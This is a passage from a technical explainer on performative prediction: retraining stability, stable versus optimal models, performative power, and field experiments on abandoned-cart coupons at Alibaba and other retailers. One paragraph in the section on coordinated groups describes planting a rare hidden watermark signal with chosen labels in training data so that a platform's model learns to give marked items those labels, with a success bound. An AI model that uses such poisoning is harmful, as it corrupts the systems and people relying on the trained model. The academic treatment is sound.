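For the loss (*y* − θ)² with *y* and θ between 0 and 1, both *G* and γ are 2. The first bound falls to 0.01 after about 770 rounds, while the second, which does not use strong convexity, takes 90,000.

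The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, not to any single model in it. In the example, the model at 3/7 produces outcomes of 1 and the model at ½ produces outcomes of 0. Each is wrong by about a half on its own data, and retraining on that data alone would give a completely different model. Averaging the parameters doesn't help, because the average is also close to ½. The operator has to keep drawing models at random, so two students with identical records could receive different labels. The result also assumes that people respond to a randomly drawn model as they did when the operator first deployed that model. This may not hold if they learn about the mixture and respond to that instead.

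Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several operators whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier result required the squares of the operators' ρ values to add up to less than 1, a condition that four apps with a ρ of 0.5 each would violate. The new theorem only requires each operator to use an algorithm with vanishing regret.

### Reaching stability in few deployments

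These methods deploy a new model for every record, which is rarely practical. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, the paper's algorithm finds a mixture that is stable to within a gap *e* after roughly *d* log(1/*e*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters, again without assumptions about how people respond. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for the small-step method in the table.

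The algorithm repeatedly cuts the space of possible models in two, using data from each deployment to decide where to cut. It still needs roughly *d*/*e*² records in total, but it collects them in large batches from a few models. The paper proves that when *e* is below 1/*d*, no algorithm can reduce the number of deployments by more than a factor of about log *d* in the worst case.

If ρ is at most 1, the operator doesn't have to keep randomizing, because the average of the models in this algorithm's mixture is a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail. As ρ approaches 1, plain retraining becomes extremely slow, but the number of deployments this algorithm needs does not grow.

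### Stable signals under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows people to respond strongly but assumes that the response has a simple form. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them more. If the platform deploys the predictor *h*, the average watch time of a video with features *x* is

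α*f*\*(*x*) + β*h*(*x*).

Here *f*\* is the stable signal, the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, perhaps the video's quality. α is the strength of this signal, and β is the strength of the feedback from the platform's own predictions. (This β is unrelated to the smoothness constant in the 2020 theorem.) Watch time and quality can be measured relative to the average video, so negative values make sense.

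The platform retrains on the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of each prediction. The penalty shrinks every prediction by a factor of 1 + δ, so the next predictor is

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ)/(1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point to α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β) if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is.

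Suppose α = 1 and β = 1.5, and the first predictor is 0 for every video. Without a penalty, retraining gives *f*\*, 2.5*f*\*, 4.75*f*\*, 8.125*f*\*, and the predictions grow without limit. On a real platform they would eventually stop growing because people have only so many hours to watch. With δ = 1, retraining gives 0.5*f*\*, 0.875*f*\*, 1.156*f*\*, and the predictions approach 2*f*\*.

A stable predictor also exists without the penalty, at α*f*\*/(1 − β) = −2*f*\*. It predicts that people will watch the best videos least. If the platform deployed it, the best videos would become hard to find and the average watch time would be *f*\* − 3*f*\* = −2*f*\*, exactly as predicted, so the predictor would look perfect if judged by accuracy alone.

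The penalized predictor ranks the videos correctly but gets the watch times wrong. When the platform deploys 2*f*\*, actual watch time is *f*\* + 3*f*\* = 4*f*\*, twice the prediction. The platform can double the predictions in its own records, but if it used the doubled predictions to display videos, watch time would rise again, to 7*f*\*. Even a correct ranking by *f*\* may not favor good videos, because *f*\* reflects whatever draws viewers regardless of the model, which could be a misleading title as easily as good content.

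Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive predictors. Each change in the predictor is β/(1 + δ) times the previous one, so β is the ratio of the second change to the first, multiplied by 1 + δ. In the penalized example, the first three predictors are 0, 0.5*f*\* and 0.875*f*\*. The changes are 0.5*f*\* and 0.375*f*\*, their ratio is 0.75, and β is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The same predictors also give α*f*\*, which equals (1 + δ)(*f*ₜ₊₁ − 0.75*f*ₜ) = *f*\*. The platform could then calculate the unpenalized stable predictor and deploy it straight away, though here that would reverse its rankings.

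The estimate requires the signal and the feedback to stay constant over those rounds. Suppose there is no feedback, but the signal grows from *f*\* to 1.5*f*\* and then to 1.75*f*\*, perhaps because a holiday is approaching. With δ = 1, retraining gives 0.5*f*\*, 0.75*f*\* and 0.875*f*\*. The changes are 0.25*f*\* and 0.125*f*\*, so the method gives β = 1, although the true value is 0. The method also fails if β changes as people get used to the system. Once the predictor stops changing, there are no changes to compare, and with limited data, noise can hide small changes well before then. If different kinds of video have different feedback, the platform has to estimate each one separately.

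### Change from outside

The methods described so far mostly assume that only the model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* treats the data as coming from a mixture of people who respond to the model and an outside population that may drift for reasons unrelated to it. If that population drifts, the stable model drifts too, and an operator can at best stay close to it. Under the paper's conditions, the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable model is at most a constant times the starting distance plus the total distance the stable model moves.

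For example, suppose the stable value moves by 0.01 between rounds, always in the same direction, and each retraining leaves the operator's model a fifth as far from the current stable value as it was before. The model then ends up at most 0.01/(1 − 0.2) = 0.0125 behind. If people respond more strongly, so that each retraining leaves nine tenths of the distance, the lag can reach 0.1. Stronger responses therefore make it harder to keep up with outside changes, even when retraining would converge if nothing outside changed.

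People who do not respond to the model can lower or raise its extra loss. The paper simulates credit applicants using records from 30,000 people. Some applicants change their features to suit the model, while an outside population does not. When the outside population stayed the same, the extra loss was smaller if that population made up more of the data, because it kept the model stable. When its average features changed at random every round, the extra loss was larger. As in the 2020 credit simulation, a formula determined how applicants responded.

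### Slow responses and memory

The shoppers in the coupon example started waiting for the discount some time after the agent introduced it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) study cases like this in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* by letting the new data depend on both the previous data and the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this setup as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which each action affects the situation in which later actions are taken.

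Retraining can still work if people respond late. In one case Brown and colleagues study, the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, the third to the one before that, and so on. Retraining converges under the same limit on sensitivity as in the 2020 theorem. The operator can also wait until every group has caught up before retraining. In a simulation with three groups, waiting took fewer retrainings to converge at the two weaker response strengths, but retraining every round converged in less time at all three strengths. The groups that responded sooner had an early advantage. Over the first ten rounds at the middle strength, the quickest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest when the operator retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

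Memory causes more trouble when past responses build on each other. Suppose each new outcome is 1 + ε*y* + εθ, where *y* is the previous outcome, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining sets θ equal to *y*, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ. The limit on ε for convergence is therefore ½, compared with 1 without memory. At ε = 0.6, retraining without memory would settle at 2.5, but with memory each change is 1.2 times the previous one, so the models diverge.

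Retraining can still diverge if the operator leaves each model in place until the outcomes stop changing. The outcomes settle at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), which is 2.5 + 1.5θ when ε is 0.6. Their sensitivity to θ is then 1.5, so retraining diverges. If ε is 1 or more, outcomes may never settle, even if the operator keeps the same model.

Farina and Perdomo also cover people who remember every past model, such as listeners whose tastes reflect years of recommendations from a music service. An algorithm with vanishing regret still does almost as well over time as any fixed model would have done on the same records. However, this result applies only to the models already deployed, and it doesn't give the operator a mixture to use from then on, because people's next response may depend on everything that came before. The comparison also uses data shaped by the deployed models to evaluate every alternative.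 The coupon shop, for example, would judge a policy of no coupons on weeks when 300 shoppers were leaving their carts to wait for a coupon.

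## Why a settled policy can still be a bad one

Retraining settles on a model that is best on the data it produces, but another model might do better on its own data. In the loan example, where μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the performatively optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. The average loss there is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at θ = 0.25.

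The optimal model wins even though its predictions are further from the actual default rates. If a bank predicts that a share *r* of a group will default and a share *p* does, the average squared error is

(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*r* − *p*)² measures how wrong the prediction is. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and a model can reduce it only by changing what people do. This uncertainty is largest when half the group defaults, and it falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) call the tradeoff between the two terms the error-uncertainty tradeoff.

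| | Stable model, θ = 0.25 | Optimal model, θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate, riskier group | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual default rate, riskier group | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss from wrong predictions | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Loss from uncertain outcomes | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two groups. It overstates the riskier group's chance of default, so the bank charges that group more interest and more of its members default. The safer group pays less and defaults less often, at 23.3% instead of 25%. The model thus steers both default rates away from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss would be 0.0069 higher than the stable model's, but the change in borrowers' behavior lowers it by 0.0111.

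### How far apart the two models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one. Again, γ measures the curvature of the loss, and *L* is the most the loss on a record can change per unit of change in that record.

To prove the bound, suppose an optimal model lies at a distance *d* from a stable one. By strong convexity, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the stable model's data by at least γ*d*²/2. The resulting change in the data can lower the loss by at most *L*ε*d*. The optimal model cannot be worse overall, so γ*d*²/2 is at most *L*ε*d*, and *d* is at most 2*L*ε/γ. In the loan example, γ is 2, and *L* is 1 if predictions must lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

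*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases where this bound is no help. In one of them, every outcome *z* equals εθ and the loss is −βθ*z* + γθ²/2. (This loss can be negative, but lower is still better.) Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so θ converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. The performative risk of each model is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), this risk is negative for every model except θ = 0, so θ = 0 is the worst model. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

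Let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. An operator who starts at θ = 1 has one of the two best models, with a loss of −0.25. On that model's data, θ = 0.75 has a lower loss, −0.281, so retraining picks it. But deploying it changes the outcomes, and its loss rises to −0.141. The next round raises the loss to −0.079. Each new model has a lower loss than its predecessor on the latest data, but a higher loss once deployed. The distance bound of 1.5 excludes no permitted model here, because all of them are within 1 of the stable one.

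Stable models can also be poor when retraining works perfectly. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, outcomes average μ whatever the model predicts, but their standard deviation is εθ, where θ is the prediction. Retraining reaches the correct average, θ = μ, in one round. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, the average squared error is 100. Predicting 5 instead would be off by 5 on average but would halve the spread, reducing the average squared error to 50. Retraining misses this improvement because each round fits the model to the current outcomes without accounting for how the prediction changes their spread.

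If a prediction fully determines its own outcome, every model is stable. Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam becomes whatever the school predicts. A prediction of 50% for everyone comes true, with an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. Predictions of 100% for everyone and 0% for everyone also come true, both with a squared error of 0, so the school has no reason to prefer one to the other based on squared error. Perdomo proved that predictions can match outcomes in every group and still have the highest performative risk, while explaining none of the variation between people.

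### What finding the optimum takes

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. In strategic classification, the bank leads by deploying a model, and applicants follow by adjusting their features. The bank's best choice is the performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest loss after applicants have responded. A bank that only retrains treats the applicants' current features as fixed, while the applicants treat its current model as fixed. They stop at a stable model, where neither side would gain by changing alone. The optimal model is never worse for the bank than the stable one, because the bank could always commit to the stable model.

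To lead, the bank has to know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. One way to find out is to change its model slightly in various directions, deploy each version, and move toward those with a lower loss. This search leads to the optimum if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex when two conditions hold. First, the sensitivity ε must be at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. Second, if the bank deploys a weighted blend of two models, any fixed model's loss on the resulting data must be no higher than the average, with the same weights, of its losses on the data each of the two would produce separately. For some simple responses, such as certain shifts of every record in proportion to θ, the risk is convex however strongly people respond.

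A bank can also rule out models without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method, developed by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, that uses the argument behind the distance bound. A new model's performative risk differs from its loss on the current data by at most *L*ε times its distance from the current model. If the stable loan model is in use, a model at θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25 on the current data, so its performative risk is at least 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The bank can reject it because the stable model's risk is only 0.1875. The bank cannot reject θ = 0.333, whose risk might be as low as 0.178. The method needs a reliable upper limit on ε, and it slows down sharply as the number of parameters grows.

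The alternative is to estimate the response and calculate the optimum from it. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method deploys randomly chosen models, fits a straight line to how the data change, and then computes the best model. For the loan example, two deployments are enough. At θ = 0, 70% of the riskier group default, and at θ = 0.2, 74% do. The slope is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, which is ε, and the formula μ/(1 − 2ε) gives the optimum, 0.333. The bank would already have these data from its first two rounds of retraining. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, getting within 0.01 of the lowest loss with ten parameters takes about 1,000 records by this method and a million by trial deployments.

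In Miller and colleagues' simulation of credit applicants, the two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while the search by trial deployments had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining when applicants responded weakly, but only the two-stage method still did well when they responded very strongly. However, the simulated applicants responded linearly, exactly as this method assumes. If that assumption is wrong, more data cannot remove the resulting error, although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a roughly correct model can still beat assumption-free methods when data are scarce.

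An agent may be unable to learn from its ordinary records how people respond to its behavior. If a lender's predictions depend smoothly on applicants' features, with no random element, applicants with the same features always receive the same prediction, so the lender may not be able to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Randomly varying the predictions solves this, provided the lender records which prediction each applicant received.

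### The coupon shop's two policies

The same distinction applies to an agent that maximizes a metric. A policy is stable if no other policy would score higher with people whose habits it has already shaped. It is optimal if no other policy would score higher when each is measured after people have adjusted to it. Research on performative reinforcement learning, in which an agent's policy changes both its rewards and its environment's behavior, uses both notions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms in the field all aimed for the stable policy, which it calls suboptimal.

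Suppose the shop stops sending coupons while 300 shoppers are still waiting for them. Half of them return and pay full price, and the other half buy nothing. The 300 shoppers who never waited bring in $9,000 and the 150 who return bring in $4,500, for a total of $13,500.

| Profit per period | Nobody waits for coupons | 300 shoppers wait for coupons |
|---|---|---|
| No coupons | $18,000 | $13,500 |
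| Coupons | $20,000 | $17,000 |

Coupons earn more in both columns. An agent that starts without them gains $2,000 by adopting them. Once shoppers have learned to wait, stopping would lose it $3,500, so it continues, which makes discounting stable. But the shop's policy determines which column it ends up in. In the long run it earns $17,000 with coupons and $18,000 if it never starts, so the optimal policy is never to discount, even though that policy is not stable.

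This result assumes that the habit outlasts the coupons. If at least 267 of the 300 waiting shoppers paid full price as soon as the coupons stopped, stopping would earn more than continuing. Neither policy would then be stable, and an agent that looked only at current profit would keep starting and stopping. If half of the 300 stay away for one period and the habit then disappears, stopping costs $3,500 once and earns an extra $1,000 in every later period, so the shop recovers the loss by the fourth of those periods. If the habit never fades, the shop never recovers the loss from stopping and can no longer get back to $18,000.

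The best policy also depends on how much the agent values future profit. Suppose it values a dollar of profit in the next period at *g* dollars now, a dollar in the period after that at *g*² dollars, and so on. Shoppers take one period to learn the habit and one to lose it. Introducing coupons is worthwhile only if *g* is below 0.67, and withdrawing them only if *g* is above 0.78. Between those values, an agent that correctly predicts shoppers' behavior would never introduce coupons but would keep them if a previous agent had introduced them.

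An optimal policy can also be bad if the agent is optimizing the wrong metric. If the agent maximized the recovery rate, offering coupons would be both stable and optimal, because a shop without coupons recovers none of the customers who leave, but the shop would make less profit.

### When the optimum depends on changing people

The shop reaches its optimum by not teaching customers to wait, but the bank reaches its own by pushing more of its riskier borrowers into default. Whether an operator should aim for the optimum therefore depends on how reaching it affects people.

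Tsoy and colleagues studied this by comparing the optimal prediction, the one with the lowest loss, with that of a forecaster who ignores feedback. In one of their scenarios, a company estimates how often its drug works, and a placebo effect makes the drug work more often when the company predicts a higher rate. Suppose the drug would otherwise help 60% of patients, and the actual rate is a weighted average of that 60% (weight 70%) and the company's prediction (weight 30%). A company that ignores the feedback predicts 60%, and the drug helps 60% of patients. The optimal prediction is 67.5%, and the drug then helps 62.3%. More patients recover, but the exaggerated figure makes it harder to find the most effective drug on the market. If the prediction had half the weight or more, the optimal prediction would be 100%.

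Ignoring feedback can be worse when people react against a prediction. Suppose road A would be the quieter of two roads 60% of the time, but drivers switch to whichever road the forecast favors. With a response of the same strength in the opposite direction, a forecast of 60% leads to an actual figure of 54%. The optimal forecast of 54.4% leads to an actual figure of 55.7%, so it is more accurate and disturbs traffic less. But if forecasts change faster than drivers can react, and drivers react strongly, the optimal forecasts swing between extremes and the traffic swings with them. These results cover only the average of a yes-or-no outcome with a straight-line response, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

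In strategic classification, optimal rules can burden qualified people. A bank that expects applicants to game its model may raise its standards, and honest applicants then have to work to meet them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a finding that, within a broad class of assumptions about how applicants behave, rules optimized for perfectly rational applicants create the greatest burden.

An operator can instead include the effects on people in the loss. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the data that a model produces. Suppose the two groups of borrowers are equally large and the bank adds a penalty of 2 to its loss for each default in the riskier group. The optimum moves to θ = 0.167, and that group's default rate falls from 76.7% to 73.3%. The safer group's rate rises from 23.3% to 26.7%, so the bank has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff. Retraining would still settle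 at 0.25, because on any given data the penalty is the same for every model.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is easier to check and reach than optimality. But a stable model can also change people's behavior, as the stable loan model does.

### Performative power

An operator gains from steering only if it can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of this ability in *Performative Power*. For each action a firm could take, they calculate the expected distance between a person's current data and the data that person would produce under the action, then average it over everyone who uses the service. Performative power is the largest such average. In the coupon example, let the distance be 1 for a shopper who starts leaving carts to get a coupon and 0 for everyone else. Coupons change the behavior of 300 of the 1,000 shoppers, so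 the shop's performative power is at least 0.3, and it could be higher because some other policy might change more.

The paper proves that the performative risk of a model fitted to current data exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. A firm with little power therefore loses little by taking people's behavior as given, much as a small seller takes the market price as given. A powerful firm has more to gain from steering that behavior. For example, a video platform could reward creators for consistent videos, whose popularity is easier to predict, or recommend addictive ones.

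Hardt and colleagues also added competition to a model of strategic classification. A monopoly had the most performative power, or ability to steer people, especially if it could personalize its decisions. Outside options reduced that power, and when two firms offered identical services, neither had any. The model assumes that users respond rationally, which real users may not do. The measure of performative power doesn't depend on this assumption, and researchers have since estimated it for web search. A firm with high performative power may not use it, and using it may not harm the people it steers.

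### People who look ahead or act together

So far, we have assumed that people respond only to the model in use. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, consider people who anticipate the next one. A level-1 thinker responds to the current model. A level-2 thinker responds to the model that retraining would produce if everyone else were a level-1 thinker. Each higher level likewise assumes that everyone else is one level below.

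Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, this foresight brings no lasting advantage. Once retraining settles, the next model is the same as the current one, so people who anticipate it behave like those who don't. Looking ahead does make retraining settle faster. For example, if each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable model when everyone is a level-1 thinker, each round leaves a quarter of the distance when everyone is a level-2 thinker, and three eighths when the population is evenly split between the two levels.

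A coordinated group can achieve more, because it supplies enough data to change the model. The group becomes the Stackelberg leader, and the operator follows by retraining. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a platform wants to predict the labels that users supply, while the users want its predictions to take particular values. A single user who supplies a false label has almost no effect, but if all users supply the labels they want to see, the platform learns to predict those labels. Coordination brings no benefit when the two sides want exactly the same thing, since selfish behavior already serves both. It also doesn't help when their interests are exactly opposed, because the group then loses as much as it gains by steering the model.

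Even a small group can succeed if it uses a rare signal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which members add something like a hidden watermark to their data and attach the label they want. If the group supplies a share *a* of the training data and the signal appears in a share *q* of ordinary data, the platform's model will give marked items the desired label at least 1 − *q*(1 − *a*)/*a* of the time. A group that supplies 1% of the data and uses a signal found in one ordinary record in 1,000 would succeed at least 90% of the time. This bound assumes that the platform fits its data perfectly and that members can choose their own labels, though weaker versions hold without these assumptions.

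A larger group of borrowers can do worse than a smaller one. Zhu and colleagues simulated borrowers whose interests were directly opposed to the lender's, and found that members gained most when the group was very small, because the lender's model barely reacted to them. In another simulation, borrowers wanted to move the lender's model to a particular target. A strategy designed for 30% of the population moved the model close to the target when 30% followed it, but when more people did, they pushed the model past the target and ended up worse off.

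## Field experiments on discounts for abandoned carts

In the invented coupon shop, half of the full-price customers learned to wait for a discount. We can work out the consequences of such a response from theory, but we have to measure its size. Several retailers have helped researchers do this by giving discounts to randomly chosen customers and tracking what they did afterwards.

### The Alibaba experiment

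The largest of these trials ran at Alibaba from March 12 to April 11, 2016. It covered more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers, according to *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020). Customers became eligible by leaving a product untouched in their cart for more than 24 hours, according to *Olin study* (Greenbaum, 2019), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked. Alibaba offered a randomly chosen group of eligible customers a discount on the products in their carts and offered the others nothing.

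Sales of the discounted products doubled on the day of the offer. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, a summary of the 2018 working paper, the median discount was 13% and the offer lasted a few hours. Customers who received a coupon were 116% more likely to buy than those who did not. A third of the recipients never saw the offer, and among those who did, the increase was 173%.

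The comparison group shows how many of these sales the coupon caused. For every 100 purchases in the group without coupons, there were 216 in the group with them, so about 46% of the discounted purchases would probably have happened at full price. An agent that sent coupons to everyone, like the one in the invented shop, would have no comparison group.

The researchers then followed both groups for another month. UCLA Anderson Review reports these differences between customers who had received a coupon and those who had not:

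| Outcome in the following month | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | +0.53% | 1,005 instead of 1,000 |
| Share of viewed products put in the cart | +0.41% | 10.04% instead of 10% |
| Price paid for the same item | −0.02% | $99.98 instead of $100 |

Together, the first two changes mean that a customer who would have put 100 products in the cart put in about 101, and more than half of that increase came from viewing more products.

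These effect sizes come from the account of the working paper, which describes a sample of 1 million users of Alibaba's mobile platform. The published abstract reports effects in the same directions but gives no sizes, and it puts the number of customers at over 100 million. The researchers may have analyzed a sample of a much larger experiment, but neither source explains the difference. The percentages are therefore best read as results for the smaller sample, and they may have changed before publication.

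The changes are far smaller than the response in the invented shop, and they did not all hurt sellers. Zhang and colleagues found that customers who had received coupons also became more likely to buy something on the platform in the following month. A seller that keeps $30 of each $100 sale would need to sell only 0.07% more to make up for prices 0.02% lower. According to RetailWire's *How does dynamic pricing affect online purchasing behavior?*, the researchers advised retailers to use better recommendations to turn the extra browsing into sales, but also to consider the long-term cost of customers becoming more strategic.

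A small average change can come from a larger change in a few people. If one recipient in 100 began putting 41% more of the products they viewed into the cart, and the other 99 changed nothing, the average increase would still be about 0.41%. A retailer might most need to know about those few customers, because they would collect many more coupons.

The later changes also affected sellers that had offered no coupons. A seller that considers only its own sales will therefore underestimate the effect of its coupons, since some customers it teaches to look for discounts will look in other shops. Lingxiu Dong, one of the researchers, told Greenbaum that sellers who learned that customers were looking for deals would have a reason to offer more deals. The platform, which carries all the sellers, would have to worry about prices spiraling downward.

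Accounts differ on how Alibaba reacted. Greenbaum writes that the results persuaded the company to "pull the plug" on cart promotions. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Alibaba chose not to expand the program aggressively, became more cautious about other targeted promotions and began considering incentives other than money. UCLA's account is better supported because it quotes the working paper, which Alibaba employees helped write. Greenbaum gives no source, but Alibaba could have ended the program after the researchers wrote the 2018 version of the paper.

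### Waiting for a discount or greater interest

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the coupons made customers more strategic, but they infer this motive from customers' behavior. They write that customers put more products in their carts "possibly because of their intention to get more shopping cart promotions", and they are equally tentative about why customers paid less.

Greater interest in the platform could explain some of the same behavior. Customers would add a larger share of the products they viewed to their carts if they began viewing products they liked better, or if the coupon reminded them that a cart is a handy place to keep a list. More browsing alone would not raise that share. The lower prices are harder to explain by interest alone, because the comparison is for the same items. They suggest that customers compared sellers or waited for sales, which they could do without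 abandoning a cart to get a coupon.

The spillover fits both explanations. Customers might fill carts at other sellers because they thought the coupon came from Alibaba itself, or because they had become keener shoppers. They would have little reason to do so if they had learned only that one particular seller rewards full carts.

A longer delay between filling a cart and buying would be more direct evidence of waiting. Dennis Zhang told Greenbaum that people were "keeping stuff longer in the shopping cart", but neither the published abstract nor UCLA's account lists this as a measured effect.

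Several observations could separate the two motives. Customers who wait for a coupon should make fewer full-price purchases in the first 24 hours after filling a cart, while customers who are merely more interested should make more. Waiting customers should come back at about the time the coupon usually arrives, and stop waiting after a few carts bring no offer. Alibaba could also have given a third group the same discount on products they had never put in a cart. These customers would have had the same reason to like the platform but would not have learned that leaving a cart brings a discount.

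The experiment is also weak evidence of what happens when a retailer keeps sending coupons for years, because UCLA Anderson Review describes the coupon as a one-time discount and the follow-up lasted a month. Suppose a customer received one coupon a month and each raised the share of products put in the cart by 0.41%. If none of the effect faded, the share would be 5% higher after a year. If half of the effect faded each month, the increase would level off at about 0.8%. The experiment does not show which is closer to the truth.

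Customers today can also learn the rule from the press, without receiving a coupon. In data Gioino reported in 2026, online furniture and mattress brands tended to raise their offers gradually, and the best discount often came in the third or fourth email, a week or two after the customer left. A customer who waits through that sequence learns that waiting earns a larger discount than a single coupon would suggest.

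### A smaller trial with almost no later change

Gopalakrishnan and Park (2021), in *Retargeting Using Advertising and Promotions*, tested cart coupons at an Asian online retailer of personal care products in the summer of 2020. They randomly assigned 14,506 customers, who had abandoned a cart between 4 and 28 days earlier, to four groups. One group received no message. The other three received a text message about an item in their cart. One of these groups was offered no discount, another $3 off a purchase of at least $20, and the third $6 off the same minimum purchase. The discounts lasted three days and applied to any product. For the next two weeks, the retailer sent these customers no personalized marketing.

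| | No message | Reminder only | $3 off | $6 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3,185 | 2,813 | 4,229 | 4,279 |
| Bought during the three days | 1.41% | 1.21% | 1.89% | 3.09% |
| Bought in the next two weeks | 6.91% | 7.00% | 7.07% | 6.47% |
| Products added to cart per customer, next two weeks | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Cart additions per product viewed, next two weeks | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

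The reminder alone made no measurable difference to purchases. Compared with the reminder, the $3 offer raised the purchase rate by 56% and the $6 offer by 155%. Compared with no message, the $6 offer raised the rate by 119%, which is close to Alibaba's 116%. More than 70% of the increase over the reminder came from customers who bought something already in their cart.

In the following two weeks, the groups hardly differed, except that customers who had been offered $6 put fewer products in their carts, the opposite of the Alibaba result. Gopalakrishnan and Park suggest that these customers had already bought what they wanted during the campaign. The drop may also be due to chance. The researchers compared every pair of groups on eight measures, for 48 comparisons in all. About two or three of those would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the offers had no later effect. The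 researchers found three, all involving the $6 group's cart additions.

Gopalakrishnan and Park conclude that there is no evidence of later harm in their setting, but their trial was far too small to detect changes like those at Alibaba. The standard error, which measures how much a difference would vary by chance from one sample to another, was 0.05 for cart additions per product viewed. A rise of 0.41% from 0.48 would be 0.002, one twenty-fifth of the standard error. A trial would need tens of millions of customers as variable as these to detect such a rise reliably. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other on this measure.

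The smaller trial also does not rule out a much larger effect on purchases. The purchase rate in the $6 group was 0.43 percentage points lower than in the group without a message, but the range of uncertainty runs from a 23% fall to a 10% rise.

These customers also had little opportunity to use what they had learned. Before the trial they visited the site about once every 15 days, and only about 36% of them visited during the two-week follow-up. The retailer already spent heavily on personalized offers, and $3 was a typical discount, so some customers may have known before the trial that abandoned carts bring coupons. If so, the trial measured the effect of one more coupon on people who already expected coupons. The effect of introducing coupons to customers who didn't expect them could be larger.

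### Why an agent would reward full carts

A retailer could avoid teaching people to wait for discounts by offering something else. *When and How to Leverage E-commerce Cart Targeting* (Luo, Lu and Li, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 22,000 mobile users that compared discounts with messages that a product was scarce. The discount was 11.4 times as effective as the scarcity message among users with products in their carts, but the scarcity message was about 2.3 times as effective as the discount among users without carts.

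An agent that learned from these results would reserve its discounts for people with full carts, which would reward people for filling their carts. The results also suggest that scarcity messages would be a weak substitute for cart coupons at Alibaba, but the comparison covers only immediate purchases. Gopalakrishnan and Park's review of the field lists the study among those that did not measure longer-term effects.

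In a more recent trial, an algorithm learned a similar rule from data. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at a large American home-decor retailer that emails its customers a daily coupon for 10% to 20% off. The algorithm predicts how likely each customer is to buy with each coupon and sends the one with the highest expected revenue that day, subject to a budget. In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly assigned 20 million customers to this algorithm or to its old one, which gave broad groups of customers the same coupon. Over 11 days, the new algorithm brought in 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit.

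The algorithm gives bigger discounts to customers who seem more sensitive to them. Recent visits to the shopping cart, clicks on the retailer's emails and past use of coupons were among the best predictors of this sensitivity. A customer who keeps looking at a full cart without buying, or who buys only with a coupon, tends to get bigger discounts. Baek and colleagues welcome part of this because it gives customers a reason to open the retailer's emails. The same pattern would reward customers for waiting for a better coupon, and an 11-day test is too short to show whether they learn to do so.

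The algorithm works against this because it predicts that customers respond less to a large coupon if they recently received another, so it tends to send them smaller ones for a while. To test this prediction, the researchers used a separate group of 150,000 customers who received a random coupon of 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% each day for 11 days. They compared customers whose best recent coupon was small (12% or 15%) with those whose best was large.

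| Difference in purchase rate, by days counted as recent | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with a small coupon today | +7.1% | +30.1% | +70.3% | +137.1% |
| Customers with a large coupon today | −1.1% | +16.5% | +55.9% | +12.6% |

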